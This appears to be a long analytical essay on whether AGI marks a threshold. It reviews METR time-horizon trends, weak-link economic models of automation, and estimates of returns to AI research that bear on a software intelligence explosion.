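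Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose the correct answer is ten characters long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each character right 60% of the time will produce a perfect answer 0.6% of the time. At 80% per character, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

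This explains away many sudden gains in ability, but not necessarily sudden gains in usefulness. A program with one fatal error doesn't run. All-or-nothing scoring is realistic for such work, and a steady fall in the error rate can make a system useful quite abruptly.

### The record of AI on longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI progress on a scale that isn't capped at 100%. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and AI research, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A one-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how long the model takes.

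In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was similar, at 196 days, but from 2023 onwards it was only 131 days. The table combines some of METR's revised estimates with a later estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

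| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

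*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. In a year, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, about 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and about 10-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Progress has sped up, but the horizon has grown through many releases without one enormous leap.

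The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is the closest to a jump in the table. In January 2026 Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the 131-day pace would have produced a horizon of about eight hours by then. Its 12-hour horizon was therefore about two and a half months ahead of the trend.

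AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years of earlier progress, so this one would not come close to counting. But that standard is strict for a fast-moving field. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, a jump would have to be ten-billion-fold to meet it. A jump from a week to a hundred weeks, worth two years of progress, would fall far short but still be alarming. For AI, it makes more sense to measure jumps in months of progress.

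### How far to trust the smooth curve

The trend holds up well. METR treats its human completion times as exact, although it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the newer set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less secure, because a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

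A doubling of the time horizon is hard to interpret, because the horizon can grow a lot when ability has grown only a little. METR's analysis assumes that each doubling in the length of a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises with length much as METR assumes. So going from three minutes to 30 minutes took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also barely rises across some range of tasks longer than anyone has tested, a small improvement could take AI from projects of a few months to projects of several years.

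People seem to have a stretch like that. Someone who can run a six-month project can often run a two-year one by making plans, keeping records and correcting mistakes. Nobody knows whether AI will be the same.

A horizon at 50% reliability also overstates the length of tasks that AI can do reliably. In METR's original paper, horizons at 80% reliability, or 4 to 1 odds of success, were about a fifth as long. Extrapolating roughly, if the odds kept falling with task length in the same way, horizons at 99% reliability, or 99 to 1 odds, would be about 200 times shorter than those at 50%. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

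METR also warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI does worse on messy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the difference is huge. He compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies did not use METR's tasks or methods, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large to ignore.

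The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, avoids some of these problems. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

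More than half of the year's gain came between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. That can look like a jump even if ability improves at a constant rate, because a score limited to 0–100% climbs fastest in the middle. Converting the scores to odds corrects for this. The odds that the AI would match the professional rose about tenfold between 2.5% and 21%, but only about 2.6-fold between 21% and 41.3%. The recent gain is large, but no larger than one would expect from such rapid progress. Even at 41.3%, the AI falls short of the professional on most projects.

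### The last missing skill

An AI's success rate at a job can still jump when its average skill improves smoothly. Suppose a job requires five skills, and the AI must get all five right to succeed. If it gets four of them right 95% of the time but the fifth only 5% of the time, it will succeed at the job about 4% of the time. If the fifth skill then improves to 90%, the AI's average across the five skills rises from 77% to 94%, while its success rate at the job rises from about 4% to 73%.

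Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that long-term memory and continuous learning could be missing skills of this kind. After a year at a company, an employee knows which customers are difficult and which records are unreliable. An AI that forgets what it learned yesterday may do well on a test of separate tasks and still be a poor replacement for that employee. The test would also give little warning of the change when someone solved the problem, because none of its tasks requires the missing skill.

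Whether the change would be sudden depends on how the missing skill arrives. If memory, the fifth skill in the example, first improved to 50%, the AI would succeed at the job about 41% of the time, so if memory improved gradually, performance at work would too, though steeply. Weak forms of memory tend to come first. For example, an AI that writes notes to itself can remember some things, though less than a person would. People can also make up for what an AI lacks. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* observes that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, while an AI can be very useful without being able to do a whole job if somebody else does the rest.

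Judgment may be a better candidate than memory. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Some of the new tasks call for judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile the models kept improving quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program passes or fails its tests. It is much harder when the task is to choose a research direction that may take years to prove worthwhile.

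That weakens Christiano's contrast between evolution and AI developers. Developers may want useful systems, but they can train only for what they can score. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* warned that developers might build AGI by training on whatever demanding tasks were easiest to measure and hoping that the skills would carry over to other work. A skill that nobody knows how to score could lag for years, as culture did in chimpanzees, and then improve quickly once somebody found a way to train it. By then the other skills might be far beyond human level. But judgment may not be a single skill. If developers have to work out how to train it separately for research, management, design and every other field, AI will catch up in one field after another.

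## Why would doing all digital tasks differ from doing most of them?

If AI catches up with people in one field after another, it will do most digital work long before it does all of it. How much the remaining tasks matter depends on how much they limit the value of the rest. A company whose AI can write a thousand programs a day gains little if one person still has to decide which programs are worth writing. Deciding is then a bottleneck task, meaning one that nobody can skip or replace with more of another task. Economists also call such tasks weak links.

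### The ceiling set by the remaining tasks

Suppose a project takes a research team 100 hours and needs its tasks in fixed proportion, so extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. AI then takes over a share a of the work, and there is enough AI labour that this share takes no human time. The people who did that work move to the remaining tasks. Each project now takes 100 × (1 − a) human hours, so the team can finish 1/(1 − a) times as many projects as before.

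If AI does half the work on each project, the same number of people can complete at most twice as many projects. The limit rises to ten times as many at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the limit, just as going from zero to 50% does. At 100%, the number of people no longer limits how many projects can be completed.

The team finishes more projects only if the people whose tasks AI took over move to the remaining tasks. If they went home instead, the others would work at their old pace and the team would finish no more projects than before.

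In practice, tasks can partly replace one another. For example, researchers who can run unlimited simulations don't need to choose each one so carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks must be done in fixed proportion and rises as they become easier to substitute for one another. When σ is between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 1/(1 − a) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this formula to AI research.

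| Share of work AI does | Ceiling, fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Ceiling, partial substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | none | none |

Once σ reaches 1, output has no ceiling, whatever share of tasks is automated, because enough of the automated work can make up for any shortage of the rest. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, when σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if machines do every task. When σ is exactly 1, growth can become explosive with machines doing only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough.

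Aghion and his co-authors think values below 1 are the natural case. Above 1, accumulating machines would make growth explode even without further automation, but growth has not exploded. The history of computing also suggests that tasks don't replace one another easily. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive.

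When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automating some of them completely can raise total output only modestly. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) considers a case in which machines do all cognitive work, which it puts at a third of US output, with infinite productivity. At the paper's preferred elasticity of substitution, 0.3, total output rises by only 18%. If machines take over only software, about 2% of the economy, the gain is under 1%. These figures are low partly because the calculation assumes that everyone stays in their present job. The gain would be larger if displaced workers moved to the other two-thirds of the economy, but it would still be finite.

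### A steep climb and no step

AI labour is limited because every running copy needs chips. Suppose a company has one human team and AI labour equivalent to 99 more teams. The table shows the company's output as a multiple of what the human team could do alone.

| Share of work AI can do | Output (σ = 0) | AI teams in use (σ = 0) | Output (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 55 |
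| 95% | 20 | 19 | 86 |
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 99 | 100 |

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, most of the AI labour sits idle until AI can do nearly all of them. When AI can do 90% of the work, the human team can keep up with only nine AI teams, and the other 90 have nothing to do. At 99%, everyone is busy. If AI then learns the last 1%, output stays the same, because all 100 teams, including the human one, were already working at capacity.

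Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove the general result for machines and workers. Further automation stops raising output once the automated share of tasks reaches the machines' share of the total labour supply. This threshold is 99% in this example, 91% if the machines supply ten times as much labour as the human workforce, and 50% if they supply the same amount. It is the same for every σ between 0 and 1, though most of the gain comes earlier when substitution is easier.

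So there is no discontinuity in output when AI masters the last task. In the fixed-proportion case, about half the total gain comes between 98% and 99%. That could feel like a jump, but it happens before AI meets the strict definition of AGI. To that extent, the example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in AI as Normal Technology that no clear capability threshold has particular significance.

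The value of human labour, by contrast, does change abruptly. At 98%, hiring a second human team would double output from 50 to 100 by putting the idle AI teams to work. At 99% or above, it would raise output only from 100 to 101, because human labour would no longer be scarce and the new team would just be one more among a hundred. Korinek and Suh find a similar sudden drop when substitution is slightly easier. With machines worth ten times the workforce and a σ of 0.2, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of the work, then fall by about 85% before automation is complete.

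The last 1% also matters if AI labour keeps growing. Suppose the company now has 999 AI teams instead of 99. If AI can still do only 99% of the work, output stays at 100, because the human team was already fully occupied. If AI can do all of it, output rises to 1,000. Being able to do 99.9% would be enough for that too, but the next tenfold increase in AI labour would then add no output. As AI labour grows, AI must be able to do a share of the work ever closer to 100% to keep human labour from limiting output, and only an AI that can do everything removes that limit permanently. This is a threshold effect in how output responds to more AI labour, though output may not change on the day AI crosses the threshold.

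How suddenly the ceiling rises depends on how quickly the remaining share of work shrinks. If AI takes over ten percentage points of the original work each year, starting from 50%, the ceiling for tasks in fixed proportion goes from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and then disappears. Most of the change comes in the last two years. But if AI takes over half of the remaining work each year, the ceiling doubles every year and never disappears. Aghion and his co-authors use a version of this second path to show how an economy could keep approaching full automation while growing at a steady 2% a year.

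Korinek and Suh argue that the difference depends on whether the difficulty of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, steadily improving AI will eventually be able to do all of them; otherwise, some will always remain. They suggest that a limit exists because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. That seems a good reason to think full automation is possible, but we can infer little from it about how long the hardest tasks will take to automate.

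### Labour that can go anywhere

An AI can do 90% of digital tasks very well and still be useless for the other 10%. Its owner can run more copies, but they all get stuck on the same tasks. When AI can do every digital task, its owner can assign extra copies to whichever task is delaying the rest.

Human labour moves slowly between fields. A country that wants more chip designers has to train them for years, and those it attracts from other professions leave vacancies there. An AI company can give a model new instructions, so the same chips can run customer-service agents in the morning and engineering agents in the afternoon. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's vision of millions of independent agents that people can send off to do projects, like an army of smart employees.

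Copying also means that the developer has to teach a skill only once. A hospital has to train each radiologist separately, but once a developer trains a model to read scans as well as an excellent radiologist, every copy can do it the same day. Where a job can't be split among many workers, the developer may be able to run the model faster instead. If a proof takes one mathematician a year of consecutive steps, a hundred mathematicians wouldn't finish it a hundred times faster, but a model that thinks ten times as fast as the mathematician could finish it in about five weeks.

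All of these advantages begin before AI can do everything. A developer can already copy its models and move them among the tasks they do well. As AI learns more tasks, the developer can move spare AI labour to more of them, until full automation lets it move that labour to any digital task. Moving labour also means giving up its previous use, since chips running AI systems that do research can't serve paying customers at the same time.

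For workers, the important difference is whether they have other jobs to move to. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argues that automating half of all jobs would lead only to a new equilibrium, because displaced workers would move to the other half, where their work would complement the machines'. People have done this after every earlier wave of automation because they are more adaptable than any machine. In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, Newman places the critical threshold at the point where AI becomes more flexible and adaptable than people. After that, AI could learn any new occupation before displaced workers could.

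This threshold differs slightly from doing every task. AI might still be unable to do many jobs when it starts learning new ones faster than people can retrain. Workers could move to the remaining jobs, but only temporarily. Newman's scenario also rightly requires robots that are nearly as capable as people, because if AI did only digital work, physical work would be an obvious alternative for workers.

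In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) shows that when AI takes over one of several tasks that a worker's skill is good for, the worker moves to the others, and pay may rise or fall. But when AI takes over the last of these tasks as soon as it can, pay must fall, because until then employers had to pay extra for a skill they could get nowhere else. The worker then earns what it would cost to run an AI that does the same job.

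### Which tasks does "all" have to include?

Restrepo thinks growth doesn't require AI to do everything. He calls work a bottleneck if its supply must grow, or its value must rise without limit, for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, doing science and maintaining infrastructure. Other work is supplementary, meaning that people value it but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He suggests that literature, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

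In his model, the economy works differently once AI does all the bottleneck work. Before that, compute and human labour multiply each other, so a shortage of either limits what the other can produce. Afterwards their contributions add up, and output grows in proportion to compute even if people still write all the novels. On this account, the argument for a threshold does not depend on AI ever replacing novelists.

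But for the economy as a whole, "all digital tasks" leaves out a lot of bottleneck work, such as laying cables, repairing pipes and building data centres. Jones and Tonetti's 18% gain is in effect an estimate of what happens if AI does all cognitive work and nothing else changes. In a steelworks or a hospital, AGI in the sense used here would still do "most" tasks rather than all, unless it could also design and operate machines to do the rest. Binder's estimates of explosive industrial growth depend on that further step.

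When a process takes place almost entirely on computers, as writing software does, doing all of its digital tasks means doing almost all of its tasks. The argument for a threshold is therefore stronger for AI research than for the economy in general.

Even when people are no longer the bottleneck, other bottlenecks remain. Aghion and his co-authors note that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are limited by the laws of thermodynamics. If something essential improves that slowly, even a superintelligent AI with unlimited productivity at other tasks won't produce unlimited growth. In the first table's terms, full automation removes the ceiling set by human labour, and output then rises until it reaches another ceiling.

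### Does the definition assume its conclusion?

A critic could object that the conclusion follows from the word "all" in the definition alone. If AGI can do every digital task, then no digital task needs a person, whatever research on AI finds. The objection is correct about this step of the argument. Broadening the definition to include research and management doesn't make an AI that can do them arrive any sooner.

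Economic models have the same feature. Restrepo assumes that computers become able to do every kind of work, including physical and social work, at some finite cost, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He concludes that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that at least one essential physical task will always be beyond machines, and concludes that human labour stays essential however much compute there is. Both conclusions follow from their premises, so the disagreement is about what machines will be able to do, which neither model can settle.

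Still, the definition doesn't imply that anyone will build AGI, that there will be enough chips to run many copies of it, or that human labour is what limits research now. The steep climb before full automation comes from the way tasks depend on one another, not from the definition. Economists can measure that dependence, at least roughly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), who also co-wrote Aghion's paper, lists the quantities to look for in any field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

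The definition is useful mainly because it narrows the objections a sceptic can make. Someone who accepts that AGI will exist but denies that it will have large effects can't point to a digital task that only people can do. They have to argue that chips will be scarce, that there are limits other than labour, or that adoption will be slow.

### Does "all" come too late to matter?

Because AI's abilities are uneven, it might do 99% of research for years before it can do the last 1%. With enough AI labour, that would already allow a hundredfold increase in output, even if no task could replace another. A laboratory that did a century's research in a year would change the world before AGI arrived. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth accelerates only when AI takes over the "vast majority" of weak links, a weaker condition than taking over all of them. For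 AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

The best objection to treating AGI as the threshold seems to be that the important effects may start when AI can do 95% or 99% of digital tasks. If so, most of those effects will have begun before AI meets the strict definition of AGI. The lower share may also be much easier to reach.

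On the other hand, people can easily overestimate how close AI is to 99%, because the share in the formula is a share of the time people originally spent, not of the number of tasks. Suppose AI can do 95 of the 100 kinds of task in a job, but the other five used to take up 40% of the working week. Output can then rise to at most 2.5 times its old level, whereas a count of tasks would suggest 20 times. Judgment and coordination may well be among the tasks that AI can't do and that take up a lot of time. If so, an AI that is superhuman at nearly everything else could raise total output surprisingly little.

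Automating all tasks rather than most of them might make no visible difference to the economy as a whole for a long time. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures: one in which machines eventually do every task, one in which 3% of tasks always need people, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If automation continues at its historical pace, average incomes in the three futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, incomes diverge within decades. In the model, they become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Incomes couldn't become infinite in a real economy, but the simulations show that how soon the last tasks matter depends on how fast AI gets to them.

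### New tasks, and tasks people keep

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries, and people still have jobs, partly because new kinds of work keep appearing. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models automation as adding to the set of tasks, and gives prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI) as an example. If new human tasks appeared as fast as AI learned the old ones, AI would never do them all.

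Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly rearrange old abilities. A prompt engineer decides what the output should look like, writes an instruction, reads and judges the result, and tries again, all of which people did before language models existed. An AI that had every basic ability could therefore do the new job as soon as somebody thought of it. Jones and Tonetti's model similarly treats tilling the soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor as successive procedures for the same task. On this view, new work protects people only while they have an ability that AI lacks.

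When people or the law insist that a human do a task, better AI cannot meet that requirement. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI as work where people may stay in demand. Most of these requirements do not hold back growth elsewhere, since insisting on human priests, for example, does not slow chip design.

The need to oversee other work could be an obstacle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls human verification the ultimate weak link, and argues that if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight still prevents a singularity. That 1% may rule out unlimited growth, but in the fixed-proportion example it still leaves room for a hundredfold increase, so the size of the human share matters. If checking AI's work takes a tenth as long as a person would have taken to do it, and people insist on checking everything,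 output is limited to ten times its old level even if the AI can do every task perfectly. Competition would also push companies to check less, so this limit would last only as long as people were willing and able to enforce it.

### Ability or cost?

The definition of AGI used here includes a competitive cost because ability alone doesn't determine how much AI raises output. In Korinek and Suh's model, if the available machines can supply only as much labour as the existing workforce, full automation only doubles output, and the ability to automate more than half of tasks adds nothing. Restrepo separates work that AI could feasibly do from work that is worth giving to it. If compute is scarce, companies use it where it saves the most and leave the rest of the work to people, even though AI could do it.

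Scarce compute would also soften the economic effect of any jump in ability. Restrepo compares two transitions. In one, compute is plentiful, companies adopt each new ability as soon as it appears, and wages move in sudden steps. In the other, AI can do the work long before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages change gradually as compute accumulates.

Full automation might arrive without a breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines that can do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if the machines never improve.

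The number of workers AGI could add depends on the supply of compute. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If an AI needed as much computation as a brain, all the world's computers together could have run only 1,000 to 100,000 AI workers in 2023. An AGI with those needs would have met every condition about ability but added fewer workers than a single large company employs. Capacity has grown since then, and an AI may need far less computation than a brain does.

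## What happens when AI labour is turned on AI research?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

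Good's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next machine 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of another input, such as computing power or data.

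One way to compare these obstacles with the growth in AI labour is to assume full automation, where no task in AI R&D needs a person, and a fixed supply of chips, since factories and data centres take years to build. If AI progress kept accelerating under these conditions through better software alone, that would be a software intelligence explosion.

### A workforce that grows with its own results

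*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., September 2026) estimates that if OpenAI fully automated its research, it could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even 2 million would be hundreds of times as many researchers as an AI company employs now.

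Better software would enlarge this workforce further. Research labour equals compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing yields. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

The returns to research effort, r, compares these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. If r is 2, total research must grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, for efficiency to double once. Each doubling therefore needs 1.41 times as much new research as the previous one. But twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

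The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months and r stays the same throughout.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2.4 years | 12.3 years |

An r of 1 corresponds to criticality in a nuclear reaction. If k is the speed of each doubling divided by the speed of the one before, then k is 1.41 when r is 2, 1.12 when r is 1.2, 1 when r is 1, and 0.84 when r is 0.8. The analogy is imperfect because a chain reaction dies out below criticality, whereas AI with an r of 0.8 keeps improving, though more and more slowly. It still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about twelve years.

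In the table, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's efforts or wait for one another's results. In the full model, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is therefore proportional to E^λ/A^β, where E is research labour, λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling the researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β) and increases over time only if λ is greater than β. In this notation r is λ/β, so the threshold is still at r = 1.

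Papers on this subject define r differently, so their values can't always be compared directly. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but the table's r values of 2 and 0.8 become 1.5 and 0.75 in his notation.

### Estimates of r

The chess program Stockfish has one of the best-documented histories of software progress. Its volunteer developers test proposed changes on a shared platform that logs every test. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the number of tests per day as the research input and converted gains in playing strength into the computing power they would save. From 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024, they estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests sped up progress by only about 31%.

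A cruder method, applied to the same data, puts chess far above the threshold instead of below it. It divides the yearly growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the yearly growth in the number of tests (23%), which gives an r of 2.4. This shortcut is reliable only when both quantities have grown steadily for a long time, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Even the better method can mislead, because developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas.

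Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years for each of four other fields. They used the number of people publishing papers in each field as the input and started from deliberately vague assumptions about r.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
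| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of the research institute Epoch AI, covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges again extend below 1, one down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise.

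*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, concludes that once AI could do all AI research, software improvements could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even with no new hardware. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both this study and the one by Erdil's team imply that past software progress would not have sustained itself with a fixed number of researchers. An explosion therefore depends on AI adding to the research workforce.

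Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because they estimate that software efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year. This result is sensitive to the efficiency estimate, and the others they list range from 1.5-fold growth a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If research input triples each year, the lowest figure gives an r of about 0.4, at which the feedback loop would fade, and the highest gives about 2.1, at which it would explode.

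Estimates of r may be too high because AI software improved while companies were increasing their training compute four- or fivefold a year. Some inventions, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore have come from the growth in compute, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips was fixed. There are also reasons to suspect that the estimates are too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and treat better AI researchers simply as more researchers, although Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

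Even a reliable estimate of r would not be enough to predict how fast progress would speed up. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.4. With that r and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, provided r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it down.

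But a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to believe for either people or AI. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. With a λ of 0.5, it would take nearly four years and require 24 doublings of efficiency, compared with 8.5 doublings on Chan's figures. If researchers often get in one another's way, an explosion would take longer, and the easy improvements might run out before it had gone very far.

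### Can ideas replace experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A shortage of chips hardly matters if careful thought can replace most experiments, but if every promising idea needs a large test, most of the 20 million AI researchers will be waiting for compute. How much the shortage matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

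To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, one per company per year, from four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought much more of it per employee. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, they used about 2.6% more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this means σ is 2.58, and labour and compute replace each other easily.

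Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the company's largest models. Computing got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Even so, the companies did not shift their spending from experiments to staff. On this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

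The two results differ because they make different assumptions about what research needs. The first would be right if any compute will do, and the second if only large-scale experiments count. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first, but they acknowledge that if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the result. The second has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company had used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The definitions may differ, but it is hard to have much confidence in a constant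 ratio of one to three.

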